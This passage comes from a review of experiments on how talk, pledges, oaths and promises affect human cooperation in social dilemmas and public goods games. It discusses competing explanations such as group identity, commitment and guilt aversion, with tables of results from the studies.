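| Leader's gift (Pogrebna and colleagues) | 81% of periods | 51% of periods |
| Pair's pledge to stay together (Deer and Bayer) | 94% of pairs if leaving is free | 25% of pairs if each must pay 400 |
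| Player's pledge to hold back (Przepiorka and Diekmann) | 53% of players | 75% of players, but 33% of groups |

Whether binding works better than words depends partly on whose behaviour we count. In Berlin, leaders whose announcements were non-binding promised a gift 81% of the time but kept only about half of those promises, so they gave less often (43%) than leaders who had to pay first (51%). Their followers gave more often than the other leaders' followers, however, because they saw a promised gift more often than the others saw a real one. Words can therefore work better than binding as long as listeners believe them, but the later periods in Berlin suggest that this belief fades.

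The contract is the exception to the pattern, since more people signed it than made the equivalent promise. This makes sense if people avoid binding pledges mainly because they fear being bound alone, a risk that Chen and Komorita's participants faced when a pledge committed only its maker, but that signers of the contract did not. Of the 25 signers and refusers who explained their choice, ten said they expected to earn more by signing and six said they wanted a sure payoff. Only five had refused, and two of them said the experiment would otherwise have been boring.

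A rule that lets one person block the contract is fragile, and the common-pool game didn't need one so strict. A player who holds back for all ten rounds loses 300 units in returns and saves every member of the group 110. If a contract bound only the people who signed it, three signers would each be 30 units better off than in a group where nobody held back, and four would each gain 140. At the 75% signing rate, about nine groups in ten would have had at least three signers.

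People might not sign such a contract as readily, though, because they would again be tempted to free ride. A player who stayed out while the other four signed would earn 1,240 units instead of 1,050. Schmidt and Ockenfels's results suggest that people may still sign, since most of their participants joined an optional but enforceable common minimum.

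## Is it the conversation, the promise or the feeling of being a group?

A contract stops people from breaking a commitment, but some groups do nearly as well just by talking, as the Brown students did when they met face to face. Talking lets people agree on a plan, promise to follow it and get to know one another, and psychologists and economists have argued since the 1970s about which of these matters.

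The answer affects how much we should expect from a pledge. A written pledge might replace a meeting if people give because they promised to, but a form filled in by strangers will achieve much less if people give because talking made them feel like a group.

### How much talking helps

Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp (2013), in *The Group Discussion Effect*, trace the research back to 1958, when Morton Deutsch had people play a prisoner's dilemma. Players cooperated in 71% of trials when they could communicate with their partner and in 36% when they could not. In a 1995 meta-analysis, David Sally statistically combined 35 years of experiments and found that talking about the task predicted cooperation better than group size, group identification or the reward for acting selfishly. On average it raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points.

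Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results on how much communication increases cooperation, measuring the gain in standard deviations so that experiments with different games and stakes could be compared. The average gain was 1.01 standard deviations. If contributions followed a bell curve, the typical person who could communicate would give more than about 84% of those who could not. The gain was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, which would put the typical person above about 89% and 68% of those who could not. The effect was stronger in larger groups, and did not differ significantly between talking before a repeated game and talking during it.

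The figure for written messages doesn't reliably predict the effect of any particular kind of message. In an experiment at Brown, a chat room nearly doubled contributions, while typed numbers had no effect. We also can't infer why talking works from the advantage of meeting in person, because seeing people's faces could make us care about them, make it harder to lie to them or help us judge who is lying.

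### Does it matter what people talk about?

In 1977, Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee varied the topic of conversation in groups of eight, whose members each made a single, private choice for real money. According to *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), each member earned $2.50 if everyone cooperated and nothing if nobody did. Whatever the others chose, defecting (taking the selfish option) gained a member $8 and cost the other seven $1.50 each, or $10.50 in all.

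| Before choosing, the group... | Cooperated (%) |
|---|---|
| did not talk | 27 |
| talked about something else | 35 |
| talked about the dilemma | 74 |
| talked about the dilemma, then each member declared a choice | 84 |

The irrelevant topic was how many people in an American state had incomes at various levels. Talking about it hardly raised cooperation, while talking about the dilemma more than doubled it. In his 1980 review, Dawes reports 72% cooperation for the last two conditions together. That cannot be the average of 74% and 84%, but the contrast with the first two conditions is just as clear.

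The declaration in the last condition was a non-binding pledge. It added 10 points, which was not a significant difference, so pledging had little effect beyond that of talking. Perhaps people had already said during the discussion what they would do. No group declared its choices without talking first, so the experiment can't show the effect of a declaration alone.

People took the decision seriously. Some asked to leave by the back door so they would not have to see whoever had double-crossed them. In a pilot group, the researchers made the choices public, and the three defectors stayed behind until the others had presumably gone. The discussions evidently included threats as well as goodwill, though in the main experiment people could defect without anyone finding out.

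Dawes and his colleagues explained the results by group identity, arguing that discussing a shared problem makes people care about the group's welfare, while discussing the incomes of strangers does not. Meleady and colleagues find this unconvincing. Psychologists can get people to favour members of their own group merely by telling them that they all overestimated the number of dots in a picture. If so little can create group feeling, several minutes of working together on a question should have created some too. Cooperation after irrelevant talk might equally have been low because the group feeling was there but too weak to matter. Dawes and his colleagues hadn't measured group feeling, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

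### Could talk simply show people where their interest lies?

In *Selfishness examined*, Caporael, Dawes and colleagues (1989) defend the identity explanation with another decade of experiments on more than 1,000 people. They recruited strangers, had each make one anonymous decision and paid them one at a time, so that nobody could expect a reward or a reprisal afterwards. Most were threshold games like the one Dawes ran with groups of seven in 1986, with $5 to give or keep and a $10 bonus.

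Talk might work in these games by helping people see that their own contribution is needed. To test this, the researchers made the need as obvious as possible by giving each group of five the bonus only if everyone contributed. Although free riding was impossible, only 64% contributed, and none of the five groups got the bonus.

Doubt about whether the others would give is enough to explain why these players didn't, though Caporael and colleagues suggest that they lacked the trust that comes with belonging to a group. If each of the other four players has a 64% chance of giving, there is only a 17% chance that all four will give. A player who gives would then earn about $1.70 on average, compared with a certain $5 for keeping the money. People may have understood the game and still not given.

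When groups of nine needed five givers, talking raised giving from 47% to 84%, and all ten groups that talked got the bonus. People could still have given out of self-interest, since a giver can come out ahead if their gift brings the group to the threshold. Another experiment therefore removed any benefit to the giver. A lottery picked five of the nine members, and each of the five received the bonus if the *other* four gave, whether or not he or she gave. In that experiment, 28% gave without discussion, compared with 24 of 25 people after discussion.

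Only five groups talked, but a jump from 28% to 96% is hard to put down to chance. It rules out the idea that talk works only by showing people how to earn more. It doesn't show whether the 24 gave because they cared about their group or because they had promised it their $5, since the conversation allowed for both.

### What if the money goes to another group?

Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes came closer to separating loyalty from promises in 1988. They divided 14 people at random between two rooms and gave each person $6. If someone gave up the $6, six other people received $2 each, so everyone earned $12 if everybody gave.

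Some groups first heard that the six beneficiaries were the other people in their own room. Others heard that the beneficiaries were in the other room, and that the people there would also decide whether to benefit them. Half of the groups then had up to ten minutes to discuss the problem. Three minutes before the decision, the experimenter told some groups that the beneficiaries had changed. Each of the eight versions of the experiment had eight groups of seven.

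| Expected beneficiaries | Actual beneficiaries | Gave without talking (%) | Gave after talking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | Own group | 38 | 79 |
| Own group | Other group | 30 | 59 |
| Other group | Own group | 45 | 32 |
| Other group | Other group | 20 | 29 |

Caporael and colleagues see these results as evidence of loyalty to one's own group. If talking had appealed to people's consciences in general, it should also have made them more generous to the other room. But where the other room was always going to benefit, talking raised giving by only 9 points.

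The two middle rows don't fit that reading well. After discussing gifts to their own group, 59% of people still gave when the money went to the other room, compared with 30% of those who had not talked. Loyalty to their own group wouldn't explain this, but having said "I'll give" might. In the third row, people talked for up to ten minutes and then learned that their gifts would help their own group after all. They gave less often than people who had never spoken to one another (32% against 45%), though they should have given generously if the conversation had made them loyal.

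Agreements account for this better. Groups that expected their money to stay in the room had good reason to agree that everyone would give, while groups that expected it to go next door had less, because they couldn't make a deal with the people there. But giving fell from 79% to 59% when the beneficiaries changed, so some people may have been giving out of loyalty, or may have felt that the change released them from their promises.

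*Perceptions of Cooperation in a Longitudinal Social Dilemma* (Henry, 2000) summarises the same researchers' finding that promises raised cooperation only when every member of a group made one. Conditional cooperation predicts this, since such players want to know that everyone will cooperate. So does group identity, if a group in which everybody promises is one that already feels united. A simple taste for promise-keeping doesn't, because someone who just hates breaking her word would keep a promise whatever the others said. According to Meleady and colleagues, most researchers now think that agreement by a majority is enough to raise cooperation.

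### What if a contribution hardly helps?

Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland found a way to make the two explanations predict different behavior. Suppose giving costs Ana $6, and her gift brings the other members $12 in total in one version of a game but only $1 in another. If talking has made her value their money as much as her own, she gives in the first version and keeps her $6 in the second. If talking has led her to promise a gift, she has the same reason to keep that promise in both versions.

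If group identity explains why talking raises cooperation, talking should raise it a lot when a contribution is effective and very little when it is not. If commitment explains it, the gain should be about the same either way. An experiment tested these predictions with 441 female undergraduates, varying both whether groups could talk and how much a contribution improved the group's chance of getting a threshold public good.

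Discussion raised cooperation by the same amount regardless of how effective a contribution was. Even when a contribution was unlikely to change the outcome, cooperation was 30% higher with discussion than without. Other analyses gave more direct evidence that group members had made commitments and then honoured them. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland also asked people how strongly they identified with their group. Their answers explained some of the differences in cooperation, but discussion still had an effect after adjusting for group identification.

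That adjustment is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because a few questions can only measure group feeling imperfectly. Some of the influence of group feeling could remain after the adjustment and look like an effect of something else.

How much the main comparison proves depends on what identity is supposed to do. Caporael and colleagues asked players how many others they expected to give. In the nine-person groups that had talked, almost nine in ten givers thought that enough people would give without them. If they were right, their $5 brought the group nothing. Caporael and colleagues count this as evidence for identity because, they argue, loyal members don't stop to calculate. By Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland's reasoning it is evidence against identity, since a person who cares about the group's earnings has no reason to give money that won't increase them.

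(The figure of nine in ten may be too high. The researchers asked after people had decided, and those who have given tend to assume that others have too.)

The 1994 experiment is strong evidence that talk doesn't work mainly by making people value the group's earnings. But it doesn't rule out a vaguer kind of group identity, in which people do whatever the group has decided because they are members. That explanation is hard to tell apart from commitment, and anyone who holds it would need to say what result could count against it.

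### Group feeling without an agreement

In 1996, Bouas and Komorita measured group feeling as well as cooperation. Three of their four conditions began with a procedure that gave members a common fate, which earlier research had found to strengthen identity. In the original procedure, a single lottery set the value of the points that everybody earned. Depending on the condition, members then went straight to the decision, discussed an unrelated topic or discussed the dilemma. The fourth condition was a control with neither the common-fate procedure nor a discussion.

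Discussing the dilemma and discussing an irrelevant topic raised group identity by the same amount, but only discussing the dilemma raised cooperation. This is evidence against Dawes's claim that irrelevant talk failed to raise cooperation because it created no group feeling.

The result also bears on Chen's suggestion that agreeing on something makes members feel they share a fate. Hoenow and Pourviseh, whose own experiment comes later in this section, explain that groups in the unrelated discussions were asked to agree on a topic that mattered to them. Agreement helped only when it was about the choice people were going to make.

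The best predictor of whether someone cooperated was whether they expected the others to. Henry, who was one of the two experimenters under the name Kelly Bouas, takes this as support for the commitment explanation, but notes that this assumes the expectations came from commitments made in the discussion. She also points out that participants played for lottery tickets and had known one another for less than an hour, so any loyalty was bound to be weak.

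Her later study gave loyalty more time to develop. She followed 119 students who met weekly for several weeks in groups of three or four and wrote joint essays for course credit. Anyone could leave the work to the others. Members' ratings of one another's contributions rose, but their sense of group identity did not. Only how cooperative a group seemed early on predicted how cooperative it seemed later. This evidence is modest, because every group could talk and she had ratings rather than a count of who did what.

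Strengthening people's identification with a group raised their cooperation in *Cooperating if one's Goals are Collective-Based* (2007), especially among people who usually put their own earnings first. They seemed to cooperate more because they thought of themselves as part of a collective, and their expectations of others did not explain the increase.

A prisoner's dilemma experiment suggests that expectations do matter. According to *Group membership, team preferences and expectations*, belonging to the same group consistently raised cooperation only when it was common knowledge, meaning that both players knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on. Whether you know that we share a group should matter if I cooperate because I expect a fellow member to do the same, but not if sharing a group simply makes me care about you. One of the three methods the experimenters used to create a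 group identity did not work.

Group feeling can raise cooperation without a promise, but the effect depends a good deal on how experimenters produce the feeling. Mulford, Jackson and Svedsäter (2008), in *Encouraging cooperation*, tested simple group labels and found that the solidarity these labels created had a real but fairly weak effect on cooperation.

### Talking without deciding

Those who favour commitment as the explanation still have to say what a discussion must produce. It might be enough for members to sense that most people intend to cooperate, or the group might have to reach a decision.

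Hopthrow (2006), in the doctoral thesis *Social Dilemmas*, put 241 people into groups of six to play a prisoner's dilemma. Some groups did not talk, some discussed the dilemma but were told not to reach a decision, and some discussed it and decided on the best course of action. Everyone then chose individually. Cooperation rose only in the groups that had reached a decision.

In the next experiment, with 250 people and a repeated game, members also voted in each round on how they intended to choose. These votes were non-binding pledges. They helped groups that had talked without reaching a decision as much as a decision did. The votes worked, unlike the typed numbers at Brown, perhaps because they followed a discussion and offered a simple choice between cooperating and not. But when groups had already made a decision, the extra information from voting could weaken the decision's effect.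 Hopthrow thinks that knowing too much about others' intentions may tempt some people to exploit them.

This helps explain why the declaration added so little in 1977. Groups that can talk freely usually settle on a plan without being asked to, so their members learn nothing new from a round of declarations.

Discussion can also change minds. In another of Hopthrow's experiments, 281 people first stated their preferred choice, and the experimenter grouped together those who preferred the selfish one. These groups cooperated as much as groups made up entirely of willing cooperators when the payoffs made it easy to demonstrate that joint cooperation was best, but they cooperated less when this was harder to demonstrate. Talk must therefore do more than let people who were already willing to cooperate find one another, which was the most Bochet and Putterman expected typed numbers to do.

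Evidence about what people say is scarce. Pavitt (2018), in *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, found only three studies from before 2005 that looked at the content of the talk, and these just noted explicit agreements to contribute. In Pavitt's own experiments, groups shared a resource that slowly renewed itself and had to avoid using it up. Almost all groups worked out a plan for roughly equal shares and stuck to it. Members rarely said that they agreed, and mostly showed it by repeating the plan or clarifying a detail.

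Groups with a specific plan, such as taking five points each per round, preserved the resource better than groups that agreed to take "a small amount". A vague plan, like the Strasbourg players' promise to contribute without naming a sum, commits people to little. Pavitt's results also suggest that counting spoken promises may miss most of the commitments people make. For example, someone who says "so it's five each, starting now" gives the others something to rely on without promising anything.

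### Talk before anyone knows about the game

All the explanations based on agreement make the easily tested prediction that talk should not help if it takes place before people have heard of the dilemma, because they can't yet agree on what to do about it.

Talking about something unrelated to the game can sometimes increase cooperation. Mulford and colleagues had people do this before they played a prisoner's dilemma. When the discussion involved coordinating on a task with real consequences, people cooperated more afterwards, both with members of their own group and with outsiders. Group loyalty doesn't explain the cooperation with outsiders, and promises don't explain it either, because nobody had promised anything about the game. Mulford and colleagues conclude that working together reminds people of cooperative norms, which they then carry over to the next situation.

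Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, also prefers an explanation based on norms to one based on identity, but she relies on a different norm. She argues that talk leads people to make promises, which then activate the norm of keeping them. This puts her much closer to Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland than to Mulford and colleagues. She differs from Kerr on why people follow the norm. Meleady and colleagues describe hers as a social norm that depends on other people's disapproval, and Kerr's as a private standard that people hold themselves to when nobody can check.

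*Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) reports a field experiment that is relevant to both kinds of norm. In northern Namibia, 216 villagers played once, anonymously, in groups of four. Each player had 10 coins, and the marginal return was 0.5. The average payment was more than the local daily wage.

In one condition nobody talked. In another, groups chatted about farming before hearing about the game. In the third, groups learned the rules and then talked freely.

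| Condition | Average contribution (of 10 coins) |
|---|---|
| No talk | 3.31 |
| Talk about farming, before hearing of the game | 4.14 |
| Talk after hearing of the game | 5.46 |

Chatting about farming brought 39% of the gain that came from discussing the game. Its gain over no talk was not significant at the 5% level until Hoenow and Pourviseh accounted for how many friends and relatives each player had in the group. Both kinds of talk helped most when a player had no friends or relatives in the group. When the other three players were all friends or family, neither kind had a significant effect, and such groups gave relatively generously even without talking. Among acquaintances, talking thus seems to partly substitute for friendship.

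Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that irrelevant talk helped in Namibia but not in the American laboratories because of its timing. Earlier experimenters had told people about the dilemma and then forbidden them to mention it, which must have made the conversation strange. The explanation is a reasonable guess, but the Namibian experiment could not test it because it had no condition with a forbidden topic. The villagers also lived in small communities where nearly everyone knew everyone else, and a chat may revive an existing relationship more easily than it creates one between strangers.

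The rest of the gain, about 1.3 coins, came from discussing the game itself. A better grasp of the rules doesn't explain it, because although discussing the game raised the share of people who answered both test questions correctly from roughly three quarters to 90%, the people who got them right gave less in every condition than those who didn't.

Greater confidence in the others did not explain the higher contributions after discussion either. Before deciding, each player guessed what the rest of the group would give on average and earned a bonus for a correct guess. The average guess was about the same in all three conditions. Players who had not discussed the game gave less than they expected from the others, while those who had discussed it gave amounts closer to what the others expected.

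This is a problem for explanations that rely on talk reassuring conditional cooperators, or on a social norm that depends on what people think others will do. Hoenow and Pourviseh suspect that people felt bound by their own words even when they didn't especially trust anyone else's. They can't confirm this, because they deliberately stayed out of earshot and did not ask about promises. In a later interview, 54% of the people who had been free to discuss the game said they had coordinated their decisions.

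The Namibian result is compatible with Bouas and Komorita's finding that expectations were the best predictor of cooperation. In Namibia, too, individuals who expected more from others gave more. Expectations can explain why one person gives more than another without explaining why talking raises the average contribution.

In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven tried to separate three ways face-to-face talk might raise cooperation. It could make people feel closer, help them judge who is likely to cooperate, or let them make promises. Promises were important but did not account for the largest part of the gain. Hoenow and Pourviseh report that cooperation rose even when participants were not allowed to promise anything. The older debate between identity and commitment mostly left out the ability to judge other people. Meeting the others helps a person decide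 whom to trust, while seeing a typed number helps little.

### Do the explanations work together?

Meleady and colleagues think that the search for a single explanation has stalled the research. In their model, a discussion passes through four stages. Members first work out what the problem is, which leads them to begin seeing themselves as a group. They then argue about whether to put themselves or the group first, and the case for cooperating tends to win because most people share ideas about fairness and everyone is better off if all cooperate. Next, a majority comes to support cooperating, which makes cooperating feel safer. Finally, the group decides, and its members feel committed to the decision. The early feeling of being a group makes people more willing to commit later.

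Each side had already made some concessions to the other. Dawes and his colleagues accept that discussion produces agreement to cooperate, but argue that group feeling leads people to act on it. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland found that identity explained some of the variation in cooperation. Henry considers commitment the main cause, but thinks identity could contribute and might matter more in groups that last longer than an hour. Hoenow and Pourviseh, who found a gain from each kind of talk, acknowledge that they can't cleanly attribute the second gain to promises, because agreeing about something important could itself bring people closer.

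There is good evidence that several things matter, but not that they work in this particular sequence. Meleady and colleagues defend the order partly by logic, since a group can't reach a consensus before it has had a disagreement to settle, and partly by its resemblance to general models of how groups develop. They expect each stage to add something, so a conversation cut short after the first should still raise cooperation slightly. But Bouas and Komorita's groups felt more united after irrelevant talk and did not cooperate more, and Hopthrow's groups gained nothing from a discussion that stopped short of a decision. Both results fit better with a model in which the decision accounts for most of the increase in cooperation and the earlier stages mainly make the decision possible.

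On that view, typed pledges at Brown failed because people were promising without having taken the earlier steps, while Hopthrow's voters had talked first, which is why their votes worked. The Strasbourg result is harder to explain, because players there gave more after exchanging signed commitments without ever speaking to one another. But the sheet they signed also gave them an argument for contributing, which is part of what a discussion would have supplied.

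## Why do people keep promises that nothing enforces?

After a group has talked and agreed on a plan, each member can still earn more by ignoring it. Many people keep their word anyway. They may fear what the others would think, feel guilty about letting the group down, or want to do what they said. Some might have contributed without promising anything, in which case their promises would only show that they were already generous.

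### Does it matter who will find out?

Kerr, Garst and colleagues (1997), in *That Still, Small Voice*, asked whether people keep commitments because of how others would react or because of how they would judge themselves. According to Meleady and colleagues, the experimenters told groups that they would videotape their discussion of a threshold public good, and then left the room. They returned to some groups with a destroyed cassette, explained that the recorder had failed, and said that nobody would ever learn who had given what. They told the other groups that they would later reveal every member's choice to the whole group.

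Cooperation after discussion was equally high whether or not people's choices were going to be public. People who feared disapproval should have cooperated more when their choices were public, so the result suggests that people were following a private norm. A second experiment tested whether they were merely sticking to an earlier decision out of habit by encouraging them to think more carefully, which did not change the effect of discussion.

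The tape removed the record, but the other members had still heard what everyone said, and a group that missed its threshold could guess that somebody had broken a promise. Publicity also could have done little to raise cooperation further if discussion had already persuaded nearly everyone to cooperate. The private norm may be weaker for typed announcements, since the Dresden students overstated their contributions much less when the experimenter read out individual figures.

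### Guilt about disappointing someone

People who keep unenforced promises may be following a private norm, either to meet other people's expectations or to keep their own word. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) proposed the first explanation, which they call guilt aversion, and tested it in a one-shot, two-player game.

Suppose Ben is deciding whether to go into business with Ana. If he stays out, they get $5 each. If he comes in, Ana can keep $14 and leave him nothing, or she can take $10 and roll a die, which pays Ben $12 unless it lands on 1. Rolling costs Ana $4 and brings Ben $10 on average. The die also protects Ana's reputation, because if Ben gets nothing, he can't tell whether she was selfish or he was unlucky.

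Let τ be the probability that Ana thinks Ben puts on her rolling. He then expects 10τ dollars, and he gets nothing if she keeps the money. If each dollar of his disappointment hurts her as much as losing γ dollars, she rolls when

10γτ > 4

With γ = 0.5, she rolls only if she thinks Ben is more than 80% sure she will. A promise can change her choice by raising τ, even if she doesn't care about keeping her word. But in the cost-of-lying model, breaking a promise hurts her whether or not anyone believed it.

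Without messages, 44% of the people in Ana's position rolled. When they could write to their partners first, 67% rolled, and the share of pairs in which both players cooperated rose from 20% to 50%. When people in Ben's position could write instead, 39% of those in Ana's position rolled, so the gain seems to have come from what people said about their own plans.

After everyone had chosen, the experimenters asked the people in Ana's position to guess how likely their partners had thought they were to roll, and paid for accurate guesses. In the version where they could send messages, those who rolled guessed 73% on average and those who kept the money guessed 45%.

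Guilt aversion would explain why players who think their partners expect them to roll, the cooperative choice, do so more often. But the cause could run the other way, because people who intend to roll may assume that others can see it in them. Charness and Dufwenberg argue that a fixed dislike of lying was not a major factor, because players with the same guess about their partners' expectations were equally likely to roll whether they or their partners had sent the message. This argument depends on the guesses too, so to settle the matter an experimenter would have to separate a promise from the expectation it creates.

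### Switching the partner after the promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to do this. He used the same payoffs in euros but removed the partner's decision, so one player simply decided for both. Each round went as follows:

1. The computer put 32 students into pairs, who chatted on screen. Each person could send two short messages, and most promised to roll.
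2. The computer then picked one person in each pair to make the decision. The other became the recipient, who had no choice to make.
3. In half of the pairs, the computer gave the decider a new recipient from another pair. It told the deciders about the switch but not the recipients.
4. A decider with a new recipient could read that person's earlier chat and learn whether somebody else had promised to roll. Deciders did so in 96% of cases.
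5. The decider chose whether to roll. The recipient guessed what the decider would do, and the decider then guessed the recipient's guess.

Recipients did not know about the switch, so a promise gave them the same expectation whoever ended up deciding. Someone who wants to avoid disappointing people should therefore roll as often for a stranger who received a promise from another person as for someone to whom they made the promise. Someone who cares about keeping their own word has no promise to keep to the stranger.

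Over eight rounds with 192 students in Jena, deciders rolled 69% of the time for the person they had chatted with and 54% of the time for a new recipient. They rolled more often for their chat partner in all six sessions. Deciders' guesses about what the recipient expected hardly differed (0.76 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.14). The table gives the percentage of deciders who rolled.

| | Same partner | New partner whom someone else had promised a roll | New partner who had received no promise |
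|---|---|---|---|
| Decider had promised to roll | 73 | 54 | 52 |
| Decider had not promised | 52 | 54 | 56 |

Deciders rolled unusually often only when they faced the person they had made a promise to. Other people's promises changed what deciders thought the recipient expected, but not how often they rolled. Deciders who had made a promise and were then switched to a different recipient put that recipient's expectation at 0.76 if someone else had made the recipient a promise and at 0.62 if nobody had. They rolled about equally often in both cases.

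Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their word. He accepts that they may also feel guilty when they break it, but disputes that failing to meet an expectation causes the guilt.

A narrower version of the guilt explanation could still be true, in which people feel guilty only about expectations they created themselves. A decider with a new partner can then reason that somebody else misled that person. Deciders' guesses about their partners' expectations also still predicted their choices after Vanberg took promises into account, although this may again be because people expect others to guess their intentions.

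Later experiments have not ended the dispute. *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation* (Casal, Mittone and Ploner, 2026) cites work by Ederer and Stremitzer in which promises raised expectations, which led people to keep them. It also cites an experiment by Schwartz and two colleagues in which private commitments did not reliably raise cooperation. The second finding fits the idea that a promise is owed to whoever heard it, but both explanations can accept that idea.

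### From two people to a group

Both games have only two players, but the sacrifice is similar to the one in a public goods game. Rolling costs 4 and brings the other person 10 on average, while contributing 10 dollars in the four-person game costs Ana 6 and brings the other three 12 in total.

But Vanberg's recipients could not exploit anybody. In a group, each member both makes and receives promises, and may feel released from her own if she doubts that the others will keep theirs. That would explain why promises in the experiments by Dawes and his colleagues raised cooperation only when every member had made one. We should therefore expect people to keep promises less reliably in groups than in Vanberg's game, especially after somebody has broken one.

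The evidence from groups tends to support Vanberg. In Namibia, discussing the game raised contributions without raising what players expected one another to give, so a wish to live up to higher expectations can't easily explain the increase. After Orbell and his colleagues switched the beneficiaries, those who still gave may have felt bound to the people who had heard their promises.

A more direct test would reshuffle the groups between the pledge and the contribution and tell only some members about the change. None of the group experiments described so far did this.

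### An oath that does not mention giving

In *Leveraging the Honor Code*, Hergueux, Jacquemet and colleagues (2022) tested the honesty oath mentioned earlier. Before participants in Paris learned what the experiment was about, a staff member invited them one at a time into a separate room and offered them a form headed "solemn oath". By signing, they swore to "tell the truth and always provide honest answers". They could refuse, and nobody else in the group learned their decision, but 95% signed.

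They then played Ana's four-person game once, with €10 each. They contributed €4.85 on average, 33% more than the €3.65 average among players who had not been through the procedure (p = 0.011). The €4.85 average includes the few who refused the oath, so the gain doesn't come from leaving out unwilling people.

Nearly all of the change came from an increase in the share of people who gave everything, from 8% to 28%. The share who gave nothing stayed at about 20%. Players under oath did not expect significantly more from the others (€4.80 against €4.34), but their own contributions matched their expectations more closely. Among those who had thought about the others' contributions, 47% gave exactly what they expected the others to give, up from 30%.

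Hergueux and colleagues infer that many people want to match what others give but pretend to be less cooperative when it benefits them. They think the oath made people act on their real preferences. The results fit this explanation, but keeping money in a public goods game isn't lying, so an oath of honesty doesn't obviously forbid it. The solemn procedure may just as well have reminded people to behave properly. The comparison group signed nothing, so we can't tell whether the oath's wording mattered.

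A more serious weakness is that the 180 players without an oath took part in 2010 and 2011, and the 120 with one in 2013. Hergueux and colleagues found no significant difference in personal characteristics between the two groups, but other things may have changed in the meantime.

### Would the people who pledge have given anyway?

Comparing people who chose to promise with people who did not is misleading, because those who promise may have been more likely to cooperate anyway. Suppose half the players would give everything and half would give nothing, whether or not they pledged, and only the first half pledge. The pledgers then give 100% and the others 0%, although pledging has changed nothing. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, 79% of those who made a promise rolled (the cooperative choice), compared with 33% of those who could have made one but didn't. Some of that gap must reflect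 the kind of people who make promises.

Vanberg's experiment randomly chose which promisers kept their partners and which were given new ones. With a new partner, promisers chose to roll the die, the generous option, no more often than other people did, so they were not simply more generous.

Another solution is to compare everyone who had the option of pledging with everyone who did not. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *The Pledging Puzzle*, did this with real donations to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Africa. They asked students in San Diego to give $5 and varied the options between versions of the experiment. Those who pledged came back a week later and either paid or changed their minds.

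| Options in the first week | Gave at once (%) | Pledged (%) | Pledgers who backed out (%) | Gave in the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give now or refuse | 31 | – | – | 31 |
| Pledge or refuse | – | 66 | 47 | 35 |
| Give now, pledge or refuse | 21 | 48 | 71 | 35 |

Pledging doubled the number of people who said yes but changed the share who paid by only about four percentage points, which was not significant (last column).

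Back-out rates reflect who chose to pledge. When people could also give at once, the firmest supporters did so, and 71% of the remaining pledgers backed out, compared with 47% when giving at once wasn't an option (p = 0.073). Many of these pledgers seem to have been people who didn't want to give but found it hard to refuse, which is the opposite of the usual worry that pledgers are people who would have given anyway.

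Andreoni and Serra-Garcia think this makes pledges useful to charities, which can use them to identify people who are undecided. They sent some pledgers a thank-you email on the day they pledged. When people could also have given immediately, the email reduced the share of pledgers who backed out from 71% to 48% (p = 0.051) and raised final giving to about 46%, significantly more than when people could only give immediately or refuse. The email made little difference when people could only pledge or refuse.

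In the first case, pledgers who received the email also reported feeling more pressure to donate. The pressure may have come from guilt about disappointing the charity or from fear of embarrassment, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. The result suggests that another person's response can strengthen a weak commitment.

These pledges were unusually weak, because people made them by choosing a sentence that said they would like to donate next week and would make their final decision then. Donors also had no fellow contributors to match or let down. In Vanberg's game, deciders who faced the person they had promised broke their word only 27% of the time.

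### Promises that people have to make

If some people avoid making promises because they would feel bound by them, requiring everyone to state their intentions might raise cooperation. Casal and colleagues tested this online with 3,003 Americans in a five-player centipede game, in which players take turns. The player in position *i* can end the game and take 10 × *i* points, leaving everyone else with 5, or pass to the next player. If all five pass, each gets 30.

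Selfish players would never get that far, because the fifth player would take 50 points instead of 30. Expecting this, the fourth would stop and take 40, and so on back to the first player, who would take 10.

In three versions of the game, every player from the second onwards could send a message to the player before them, promising either to pass or to take the points. The message was mandatory in one version, optional in another, and cost 5 points in the third.

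| Version | Promised to pass (%) | Promisers who passed (%) | All players who passed (%) | Chance that all five pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | – | 61 | 7 |
| Message required | 81 | 78 | 69 | 15 |
| Message optional | 60 | 81 | 64 | 10 |
| Message optional, costs 5 points | 27 | 82 | 60 | 8 |

Only the required message raised passing significantly compared with no messages (p = 0.006). About four in five promisers kept their word in every version, so the versions differed mainly in how many people made a promise. Casal and colleagues had expected people to take optional and paid promises more seriously, but recipients responded to them much as they did to required ones.

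The figures also provide evidence about selection. When messages were optional, only 39% of the silent players passed. If the additional promisers in the required version had behaved like them, the share of promises kept would have fallen to about 71%. It was 78%, which implies that roughly two thirds of the additional promisers kept their word. This estimate assumes that people who would have promised voluntarily behaved the same when they had to send a message. If so, making a promise changed what some people did, although the additional promisers may have been the more cooperative of those who would have stayed silent.

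Keeping a promise in this game often cost players nothing. If everyone else passes, the second player earns 30 by passing and 20 by stopping, and the third earns 30 either way. Only the fourth and fifth players lose money by keeping their word. We therefore can't infer from the rate of promise-keeping how many people would keep their promises in a public goods game, where giving always costs the giver money. The leaders in Berlin, who lost money by giving, broke nearly half of their promises.

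Players may also have taken the required message as a sign of what the experimenters considered proper. Casal and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation, along with a wish to stay consistent with one's own statement. The centipede result is a reason to try a compulsory promise in the ordinary game, since the optional one at Brown had little effect without punishment.

### Does it matter who is pledging?

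Even if many people keep their word, a conditional cooperator needs to know whether the others in the group do. At Brown, groups in which people broke their announcements early gave less later, but those groups may have had more selfish members from the start. Goeschl and Soldà avoided this problem by measuring people's honesty in one game and then placing them in new groups for another.

Their participants, recruited online, first played a version of the trust game in which the second player could promise to roll. The researchers then put two first players and one second player, who had not met before, in each group of three. The groups played five rounds of the taking game described earlier, in which each member pledged and then took up to 20 tokens. Each token taken paid the taker 10 cents, and each token left in the fund paid every member 5 cents.

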